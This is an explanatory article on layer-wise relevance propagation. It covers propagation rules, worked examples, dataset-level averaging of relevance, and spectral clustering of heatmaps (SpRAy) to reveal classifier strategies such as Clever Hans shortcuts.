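# Summarising neural network behaviour across datasets with relevance propagation

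## How relevance propagation explains a single prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains the output of a trained neural network one prediction at a time. It takes one number that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "horse" on a particular photograph, and splits it into positive and negative shares for the individual pixels. The same calculation gives a share, called relevance, to every unit inside the network. Later methods pool the results from many inputs to describe what a network does across a class or a whole dataset, and these methods have the properties of the single-input calculation they build on.

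### Layers, units and scores

A neural network computes its output in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit produces one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activations in the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that only the activations change from one input to the next.

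Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply small filters, each with the same weights at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. Every number in a channel measures the same pattern at a different place, so researchers often treat the channel as a single unit. After the convolutional layers, many classifiers have a few fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. These are followed by one output unit per class, whose activation is the score for that class.

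LRP starts by giving the output unit of interest relevance equal to its own score and every other output unit zero, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Each class therefore has its own explanation of the same image. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used the score before the final sigmoid or softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. A sigmoid turns an input of zero into 0.5, so using its output would leave relevance to distribute even when there was no evidence either way.

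A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, write that local methods show where the important features lie in an input, while global methods show what the network has learned to detect. In a linear model the two kinds of explanation are similar because the same weights apply to every input. In a nonlinear network the important features can change from sample to sample. For example, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Ancona and colleagues instead use both terms for attributions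 that describe a single input, calling an attribution "global" when it measures a feature's effect against a baseline and "local" when it measures the effect of a tiny change.

### The propagation rule and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, both for neural networks and for an older type of image classifier. Write $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ in one layer and $w_{ij}$ for the weight from it to unit $j$ in the next layer up. The product $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$, plus the bias if there is one. The basic rule, LRP-0, computes the relevance of the lower unit from the relevances $R_j$ above it:

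$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Relevance propagation works from the output back to the input, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions in the forward pass. A lower unit usually feeds several upper units, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The pixels' relevances can be drawn as an image, called a heatmap.

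Relevance goes through a ReLU unchanged. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several activations, so the relevance goes to that one. Layers that multiply two signals need their own rule. For a product of a signal and a gate, *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) assigns all relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the view that the gate only scales the signal. The attention layers of language models need further rules.

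Since the shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ of each upper unit add up to one when there is no bias, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = f(x)$$

This property is called conservation, and $f(x)$ is the output score. Biases disturb conservation because, as Bach and colleagues show, the units below $j$ together receive $R_j$ multiplied by $(1 - b_j/z_j)$, where $b_j$ is the bias. If the contributions add up to 3 and the bias adds 1, three quarters of the relevance passes to the lower units and the bias absorbs the rest. A negative bias instead inflates the total. One remedy is to spread the missing relevance over the lower units.

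Conservation alone gives very little information about which pixels matter. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method could satisfy conservation by giving every pixel an equal share of the score, or by giving the entire score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues accordingly define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can meet. Whether a heatmap is informative depends on how the method divides the score among the pixels, and more than one division is defensible.

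### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases:

- $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$
- $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$
- $y = 2h_1 - h_2$

For the input $x = (1, 2)$, the hidden activations are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is $y = 6 - 1 = 5$.

The backward pass starts with relevance 5 at the output. The contributions to $y$ are 6 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$, so $h_1$ gets $(6/5) \cdot 5 = 6$ and $h_2$ gets $(-1/5) \cdot 5 = -1$. The relevance of $h_2$ is negative because $h_2$ lowered the score.

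The next step splits each hidden unit's relevance between the inputs. The inputs contributed 1 and 2 to $h_1$, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. They contributed 2 and −1 to $h_2$, which add up to 1. The relevance of $h_2$, which is −1, therefore splits into $(2/1) \cdot (-1) = -2$ for $x_1$ and $(-1/1) \cdot (-1) = +1$ for $x_2$. The second input also receives positive relevance through $h_2$ because it lowered the value of a unit that lowered the output.

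| | through h1 | through h2 | relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| x2 | +4 | +1 | 5 |

The totals are 0 and 5, and they add up to the output as conservation requires.

The relevance of $x_1$ is zero even though the network uses it strongly, because its contribution of +2 through $h_1$ cancels its contribution of −2 through $h_2$. A small change in $x_1$ leaves the output at exactly 5. But removing $x_1$, which gives $x = (0, 2)$, switches off $h_2$, lowers $h_1$ to 2 and reduces the output to 4. So a relevance of zero can mean either that a feature had no effect or that it had two opposing effects, and the input heatmap does not distinguish between them. The relevances of the hidden units at least show that there were two routes.

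### The link to gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes, not how much that input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 regardless of the amounts invested. With 1,000 in the first investment and 10 in the second, the contributions to the forecast are 1,050 and 100, so the first investment contributes more despite its smaller gradient. These contributions are calculated by multiplying each gradient by its input, an attribution method known as gradient times input.

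In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives exactly the same result. Shrikumar and colleagues showed why by following the denominators. Suppose that the relevance of an upper unit is $R_j = a_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $a_j$. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the output itself and the gradient is 1. For an active ReLU unit $z_j$ and $a_j$ are equal, so they cancel:

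$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$$

The sum runs over the active units, and by the chain rule it equals the gradient with respect to $a_i$. The relevance of the lower unit therefore has the same form, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the input. In the example, the gradients are $2 - 2 = 0$ for $x_1$ and $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$ for $x_2$. Multiplied by the inputs 1 and 2, they again give 0 and 5. The equality also holds with biases if the denominator includes them, but relevance is then no longer conserved.

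Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. They showed that the basic rule, with only a tiny stabilising term in the denominator, equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope of each activation function $f$. For ReLU the ratio and the slope are equal. For the hyperbolic tangent the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which is still a sensible measure of contribution. For the sigmoid it is not, because $f(0)$ is 0.5 and the ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. In their experiments the attributions then concentrated on a few features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence for ReLU networks in a different way and confirms it numerically.

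LRP-0 therefore adds nothing to gradient times input in a ReLU network. Like the gradient, it assigns zero relevance to inactive units, even when their inactivity affects the output. Anything more that LRP contributes in these networks has to come from its other rules.

### The other rules, and why layers differ

LRP-0 can produce very large relevance scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's two inputs contribute 2 and −1.9, their sum is 0.1, so the rule assigns 20 times the unit's relevance to the first input and −19 times to the second. Relevance is still conserved, but a deep network can repeat this amplification many times. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that applying LRP-0 uniformly usually produces a noisy explanation.

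The epsilon rule enlarges the denominator by a small constant $\epsilon$ that has the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factors 20 and −19 shrink to 10 and −9.5. However, the added constant absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large $\epsilon$ absorbs nearly all of it.

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule without this leak, the alpha-beta rule, which normalises positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its simplest setting keeps the positive group only. When the activations below are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, this is the z-plus rule. Writing $w_{ij}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

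$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

The gamma rule replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$ in both the numerator and the denominator, which makes positive weights count for more without removing negative ones. With $\gamma = 0$ it is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus.

Applied to the two-input network, the rules give these relevances:

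| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | input total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in both layers | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| epsilon in both layers (ε = 1) | 5 | −0.83 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| LRP-0 at the output, gamma below (γ = 1) | 6 | −1 | 0.67 | 4.33 | 5 |
| LRP-0 at the output, z-plus below | 6 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| z-plus in both layers | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

Setting $\epsilon$ to 1, far larger than anyone would use as a stabiliser, makes the leak easy to see because a third of the output is lost. The contributions at $x_1$ also no longer cancel, because $\epsilon$ damps the route through the weakly active $h_2$ more than the route through $h_1$. With z-plus in both layers, $h_2$ receives no relevance, although it lowered the score by 1. That setting is therefore unsuitable for counting which internal units oppose a class.

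The early rules were heuristics. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced, supplied a derivation for some of them. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there. Montavon and colleagues carry out one expansion per unit: they treat the unit's relevance as a function of the activations below it, choose a point where that relevance is zero, and assign to each lower unit the slope at that point times the distance from it. Which points are admissible depends on what values the lower layer can take. For non-negative activations the result is the z-plus rule. For pixels, which lie between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, the result is the z-B rule. It divides relevance in proportion to the following quantity instead of $z_{ij}$:

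$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-$$

Here $x_i$ is the pixel value and $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of the weight. Neither term can fall below zero, so no pixel gets a negative share. Montavon and colleagues tested this on a network with 400 hidden units that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The z-B heatmaps were blurred but covered the right digit completely. Heatmaps from squared gradients were patchy and put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. The formal guarantee that relevance is conserved and never negative covers networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases. For deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues have to assume a function that links the activations in one layer to the relevance above it, so the theory is a good motivation for the rules but not a proof.

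Researchers mix rules by layer. Near the output they mostly use LRP-0 or epsilon, which retain the negative evidence that often separates one class from another. In the convolutional layers, where many small positive and negative contributions are summed, they tend to use gamma or z-plus, which avoid division by a near-zero sum. For the pixels they use a rule that accounts for the range of pixel values. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon, gamma and z-B in that order from output to input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison for geoscience, describes a similar recipe that earlier work had recommended as best practice, with the basic rule in fully connected layers and alpha-beta in convolutional ones. The layer boundaries vary between authors. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, for example, uses LRP-0 at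 the top and epsilon in the middle. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions a simpler option for computer vision, which is to use the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in every hidden layer, leaving no parameter to tune.

No single setting of the propagation rules works best in every case. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a version with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which subtracts the negative part, worked well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only version was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Heydari and colleagues found epsilon the best LRP rule when they deleted internal channels and measured the effect on the output, but they add that tests against the true location of an object have favoured rules such as z-plus. Because the best rule depends on the test, a heatmap is an incomplete result unless it is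 reported with the rules that produced it. Some critics object to the rules more fundamentally, arguing that certain heatmaps barely depend on what the network has learned.

### Relevance inside the network

A heatmap shows only the last step of LRP's backward pass. Earlier steps compute a relevance for every hidden unit, so these values take no extra computation. Adding up a convolutional channel's relevances over all its positions gives one number per channel for each prediction. Most of the dataset-level methods use these numbers as input.

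Relevance differs from activation. In the example, $h_2$ has activation 1 and relevance −1, so a list of activations would show that it was moderately active but not that it lowered the output. Suppose the network had a second output, $y' = 4h_2$. For the same input, the activations would still be 3 and 1, but an explanation of $y'$ would give $h_1$ a relevance of 0 and $h_2$ a relevance of 4. A unit's activation depends only on the layers below it, while its relevance also depends on the layers above it and on which output is being explained. Bach and colleagues stressed this difference when they distinguished LRP from plotting activations.

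Heydari and colleagues compared channel rankings by activation and by LRP in two networks, one that outlines floods in drone images and one that detects cars. They deleted channels in order of importance in one test, inserted them in another, and recorded the change in the output over 100 validation images. Rankings by activation did only slightly better than random ones, while rankings by LRP with the epsilon rule and by two gradient-based methods were clearly better. The advantage therefore comes from taking the upper layers into account and is not unique to LRP.

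### Reading heatmaps one at a time

It is hard to learn about a network by looking at many LRP heatmaps, partly because a heatmap marks a location without showing which feature is there. Achtibat and colleagues describe a bird classifier whose heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlights the head with its black eye and red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier relied on colour or shape. Looking at more heatmaps would not settle this, because those for other birds almost always highlight the head or upper body too. Methods that restrict the backward pass to one internal channel at a time address this problem.

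The other part is the number of heatmaps. PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes, contains 9,963 images, and each class score has its own heatmap, so a single network has nearly 200,000 to inspect. People can find problems in such a collection by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that the heatmaps of an older type of classifier concentrated on the lower left corner of horse pictures, where about one in five carried a source tag that revealed the class. But they call this work "a laborious and costly process which does not scale well", and it missed a problem in their neural network, which had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders. They had gone through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, and found it only after an algorithm had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

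## Averaging relevance over a dataset

Averaging heatmaps is the simplest alternative to looking through them one by one. It takes almost no extra computation and can cover any number of inputs, but the average can show a pattern that occurs in none of the individual heatmaps.

### Signed, absolute and proportional averages

Write $R_i(x_n)$ for the relevance of an input feature or hidden unit $i$ in sample $x_n$. Over $N$ samples, the mean signed relevance and the mean absolute relevance are:

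$$\bar{R}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} R_i(x_n) \qquad\qquad \bar{A}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} |R_i(x_n)|$$

A feature's mean signed relevance is how far it raised or lowered the score on average. If the propagation rules conserve relevance, the mean signed relevances of all features add up to the mean score. A feature's mean absolute relevance measures how strongly it contributed to the predictions in either direction, and these values need not add up to the mean score. Global summaries of Shapley values, another attribution method, use the same two averages.

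A third summary is the share of total relevance. It expresses each feature's relevance as a fraction of all relevance in the sample before averaging:

$$\bar{S}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{|R_i(x_n)|}{\sum_k |R_k(x_n)|}$$

The shares of all features add up to 1, so they show which features the network relied on most, but not how high the scores were.

### Cancellation and mixed strategies

Suppose a feature has relevances +3, +3, −3 and −3 in four samples. Its mean signed relevance is 0, the same as for a feature the network does not use, while its mean absolute relevance is 3. Such cancellation can easily happen in a medical model, for instance, where age might raise the risk score for some patients and lower it for others. Reporting both averages makes the cancellation visible.

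However, the mean absolute relevance can't recover effects that cancel within a single sample. In the two-input network of the previous section, $x_1$ has zero relevance for the input (1, 2) because its effects through the two hidden units are +2 and −2. For (2, 1), the effects are +4 and −4. The mean relevance and the mean absolute relevance of $x_1$ over these inputs are therefore both zero, although the network used $x_1$ each time.

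Averages also fail when a network recognises a class in more than one way. If two features have relevances (4, 0) in one sample and (0, 4) in another, their mean is (2, 2), which describes neither sample. Taking absolute values doesn't change the mean, and each feature's share is one half. A dataset in which every sample had relevances (2, 2) would give the same results.

*Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (2021), which averages heatmaps from another method, Grad-CAM, describes the same problem for regions of an image. The mean can look much the same whether every heatmap covers a region evenly or each one concentrates on a different spot within it. Reporting the standard deviation across samples helps a little, since it is 2 for both features in the mixed case and 0 in the uniform one. But samples with relevances (4, 4) and (0, 0) would also have a mean of (2, 2) and a standard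 deviation of 2, so the standard deviation shows that the samples differ but not which features are relevant together. The usual remedy is to cluster the heatmaps first and average within each cluster.

### Normalising samples and choosing the class

Samples with high scores have more relevance to distribute, so they dominate an average of raw values. Suppose two features receive relevances of 8 and 2 in a sample with a score of 10, and 0.1 and 0.9 in a sample with a score of 1. The first feature has a much higher mean relevance (4.05 against 1.45), but the second has a higher mean share of the score (0.55 against 0.45). Raw averages are appropriate for studying what produced the scores, and mean shares for studying what a typical prediction relied on.

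Dividing relevances by their signed sum instead of the sum of their absolute values is risky. Relevances of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by their sum gives 50 and −49, and this one sample could dominate the average over a whole dataset.

Normalising each sample separately also removes differences in strength that may matter. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) therefore scales LRP heatmaps of tissue images by the largest value across all of them, so weak heatmaps stay weak and readers can compare image tiles.

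The analyst must also choose whether to explain the true class or the predicted class of each sample. Explaining the true class shows the evidence for the correct label, even in samples that the network misclassified. The predicted class is the one to explain if the aim is to show the basis for the network's decisions, including the wrong ones. A photograph of a horse that the network classifies as a car counts towards the horse average in the first case and the car average in the second. The two methods give nearly the same averages for an accurate network, but at 70% accuracy they explain different classes for three samples out of ten.

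### When positions are comparable

Averaging relevance over samples only makes sense if position $i$ means the same thing in every sample. Tables meet this condition, since a blood pressure column holds blood pressure in every row, but photographs usually don't, because the same pixel may show a sail in one picture and the sky in another.

Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with their ship classifier. Its heatmaps highlight different parts of different ships, but their average highlights only the centre of the image. The average shows where ships tend to appear in photographs, but not which parts of a ship the network recognises.

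*Global explainability in aligned image modalities* restricts averaging to aligned image types, in which positions correspond across images. Brain scans can meet this condition after registration, in which software deforms each scan to match a standard template. A given voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) then lies in roughly the same part of every brain.

Even when single positions don't correspond across images, whole regions or objects may. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that however an image is divided into regions, the relevance can be summed within each one, and the totals still add up to the score. But these totals depend on region size. A region of 1,000 voxels with relevance 0.01 each has a total of 10, while a region of 100 voxels with relevance 0.05 each has a total of only 5, even though each voxel is five times as relevant. The review *Applications of interpretable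 deep learning in neuroimaging* describes three regional summaries from work on Alzheimer's disease: the sum, the mean per voxel (which corrects for size), and the gain over healthy people. The gain shows where explanations for patients and healthy people differ most.

### Following game objects during training

Lapuschkin and colleagues used object regions to study how a network learns the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network receives the screen images and estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. The researchers explained the estimate for the action it rated highest.

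The researchers trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each and saved a copy after every epoch. A fully trained network then played 2,000 frames, from which they took 500 early and 500 late ones. They gave these same frames to every saved copy. This let them examine whether a situation was already relevant to a network early in training, before the network could have reached it by its own play.

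For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel (the cleared bricks in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall), they computed the relative relevance:

$$r = \frac{R_O / n_O}{R_F / n_F}$$

Here $R_O$ is the relevance of the object's pixels, $n_O$ is their number, and $R_F$ and $n_F$ are the same quantities for the whole frame. Dividing by the number of pixels corrects for the object's size. An object that covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance has $r = 10$, and an object with average relevance per pixel has $r = 1$. Dividing by the total relevance was necessary because better-trained networks predict higher rewards and so have more relevance to distribute.

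In all six runs combined, the ball became relevant first and the paddle a few epochs later. The tunnel followed after about 40 to 50 epochs, and its relevance rose until about epoch 80 before levelling off. This matches how the networks learned to play, which was to dig through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around above it, scoring points without the paddle.

The researchers repeated the analysis with other networks. In one with a single fully connected layer instead of two, relevance was concentrated on the ball and paddle very early, but the tunnel never became relevant. This network returned only three out of four balls and played below human level. When the researchers replaced LRP with the size of the gradient, the tunnel received no weight in any network, so the gradients did not show the change of strategy. The gradients also peaked near the ball instead of on it, marking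 places where the ball's presence would have changed the estimate most.

The analysis avoids cancellation because it uses the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which produces no negative relevance as long as the explained output is positive. Without negative relevance, the analysis can't show whether an object counted against an action. It also depends on a person listing the objects beforehand, so a strategy that relied on some other part of the screen would not appear in the curves.

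### Comparing brain scans with and without the skull

The best-documented use of averaged heatmaps on registered images concerns Alzheimer's disease. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) proposed LRP for networks that diagnose the disease from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). According to the neuroimaging review, such studies consistently pointed to the hippocampi and other structures in the temporal lobe. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the way scans are prepared affects what a network learns. An earlier version was titled *Pfungst and Clever Hans*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people.

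The dataset contained 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all registered to the same template. The researchers prepared the scans in eight ways. Four versions showed the whole head, and four were skull-stripped, meaning that software had removed everything outside the brain. Within each group, one version kept the full grey levels, and the other three reduced every voxel to black or white at a threshold set as a percentage of the typical white matter intensity. Thresholding removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes.

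The researchers trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, with different data splits and starting weights. They took the run with the best validation accuracy and averaged its LRP heatmaps over the test scans. They also compared that run's heatmaps with those of the reference network, which was trained on skull-stripped scans with full grey levels.

| Image values | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped | Heatmap correlation with reference, whole head | Heatmap correlation with reference, skull-stripped |
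|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | (reference) |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the images kept their full grey levels, removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points. Then removing the grey levels lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. The mean heatmaps for the skull-stripped versions were similar, with most relevance at the edge of the brain tissue. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and on its outline, which skull-stripping makes unusually sharp, and hardly at all on the texture of the tissue.

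The heatmaps revealed a difference between the networks that accuracy did not. Accuracy was almost the same for whole-head scans at the highest threshold (78.0%) and skull-stripped scans at the lowest (78.1%), but the heatmap correlations with the reference were 0.23 and 0.58. This suggests that the two networks relied on different parts of the scans.

It is debatable whether the outline is a Clever Hans cue. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues call volume a well-established feature, whereas a watermark on a horse picture has nothing to do with horses. Their result is better evidence that preprocessing steered the networks towards one kind of sign of disease than that the sign was spurious. The mean heatmaps also come from one selected run per version, so they average over scans but not over networks. Registration does not fully correct for shrinkage, which varies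 between brain regions, so positions in different scans correspond only approximately.

### The class-by-unit table

Hidden units avoid the alignment problem. A channel's relevance, summed over all positions, is comparable between two photographs even if the objects are in different places. Averaging these sums for each class gives a table with one row per class $c$ and one column per unit $u$:

$$M_{cu} = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} R_{u \leftarrow c}(x)$$

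Here $D_c$ is the set of samples used for class $c$, and $R_{u \leftarrow c}(x)$ is the relevance of unit $u$ when the explanation starts from the score for $c$. For the two-input network with its outputs $y = 2h_1 - h_2$ and $y' = 4h_2$, averaging over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives:

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| relevance for y | 6 | −2.25 |
| relevance for y' | 0 | 9 |
| activation | 3 | 2.25 |

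Both units are clearly active, but the relevances show that $h_1$ matters only for $y$, while $h_2$ supports $y'$ and counts against $y$.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) computes such relevances for a network that reads stretches of zebrafish DNA 512 letters long. The network has 352 units in five convolutional layers and predicts how accessible each stretch is in 12 types of embryonic cell, which indicates whether regulatory proteins can bind there. The evaluation set contains the 1,500 stretches most specific to each cell type, 18,000 in total. The study shows mean absolute relevance as the size of a dot and the direction of the effect as its colour, so a unit is still visible when its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Above the first layer, the study uses LRP-0, which keeps negative relevance. LRP-0 matches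 gradient times input in a ReLU network, so that simpler method would give essentially the same values.

Much of the accessibility signal is common to all cell types, so a unit can have high relevance for every cell type without helping to tell them apart. The study therefore subtracts each unit's mean relevance across the classes within each sample. Relevances of 5, 5 and 8 for three classes become −1, −1 and 2, which leaves only the differences between classes.

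It then selects units by statistical tests instead of by the size of their relevance. A unit or group of similar units passes if its relevance carries information about the measured accessibility that the rest of the layer does not. The tests selected 112 of the 352 units. Those in the first layer were mostly specific to one cell type, while those in layers two to four were often relevant to several related types. Many of the DNA patterns that the selected units responded to matched the known binding patterns of proteins active in the corresponding cells.

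A simulation in the same study shows why ranking units by mean absolute relevance would not have been enough. The simulated network used 16 units, eight that responded to DNA patterns affecting the measured outcome and eight shortcuts that responded to patterns with no effect on it. On average, only about half of the eight units with the highest mean absolute relevance were right, and these eight included at least one wrong unit in nearly all of 200 repetitions. More data did not help, because the network used both kinds of unit equally. The tests selected a wrong unit in only about 5% of repetitions, and with 2,000 or more samples they found nearly all the right units.

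The ranking correctly showed that the network used the shortcuts. Mean relevance measures what a network uses, but judging whether the network should use it requires information about the outcome itself. Even the tests are limited, because a shortcut passed as a stand-in when it was correlated with a unit that detected a real pattern but that the network ignored.

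## Clustering heatmaps to find distinct prediction strategies

If a network recognises a class in several ways, it makes sense to group its heatmaps before averaging them. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. Unlike their analysis of Breakout, SpRAy doesn't need a list of objects drawn up in advance, so it can reveal strategies that nobody thought to look for.

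### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy usually works on one class at a time. It starts by computing an LRP heatmap for every image and shrinking them all to the same size. For photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which turns each heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Grids between 5 × 5 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.

The algorithm then links each heatmap to the $k$ others that are closest to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which is about 7 for 1,000 heatmaps. The links form a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the matrix with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian $L$ and its normalised form, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes, are:

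$$L = D - W \qquad\qquad L_{\mathrm{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L \, D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvalues of either matrix show how many separate groups the graph contains. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, and this constant is the eigenvalue. Multiplying $L$ by a list $v$ gives the following for heatmap $i$:

$$(Lv)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

Suppose a group of heatmaps has no links to the rest, and $v$ is 1 for its members and 0 for all others. Linked heatmaps then have equal values, so every difference in the sum is zero, and so is the eigenvalue. Each separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero, and this is also true for the normalised form.

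As an example, take six heatmaps with only two cells each:

| Heatmap | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 8 |
| F | 2 | 9 |

With $k = 2$, heatmaps A, B and C link only to each other, as do D, E and F, so the graph is two separate triangles. Every heatmap has two links, so the diagonal entries of $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ are 1 and the entry for each link is −0.5. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Two of them are zero, so there are two clusters.

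Groups in real data are seldom completely separate. If a link joined C and F, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.63. Only one is now exactly zero, but there is still a large jump after the second. This jump is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is an estimate of the number of clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the limits of this method with samples from four bell curves. When the curves were narrow, the four smallest eigenvalues were zero. With moderate overlap, there was still a clear gap after the fourth. With considerable overlap, the gap disappeared, and the number of groups could no longer be read from the eigenvalues.

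The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues also give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, called the spectral embedding. A standard algorithm such as k-means can use these coordinates to assign each heatmap to a cluster. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can draw the result as a two-dimensional map, with similar heatmaps close together. Finally, a person looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decides what they have in common.

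The choice of $k$ limits how small a separate cluster can be. Each heatmap has at least $k$ links, so with $k = 7$ a group of five must link to heatmaps outside it, however distinctive it is. Very rare strategies can therefore merge into larger groups. A smaller $k$ would make this less likely but could split groups that belong together.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the two PASCAL VOC classifiers, a neural network and an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, whose heatmaps they had already inspected by hand. The Fisher-vector classifier describes small patches of an image by their edges, summarises how these descriptions differ from typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It makes a summary for the whole image and each of seven parts, so it can learn to respond to something that tends to appear in the same area. The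 two classifiers found horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

For the Fisher-vector classifier, the eigenvalues for "horse" had clear gaps after the third and fourth values, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four clusters of heatmaps. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping. The remaining two clusters contained images with the source tag, in portrait format in one cluster and landscape in the other.

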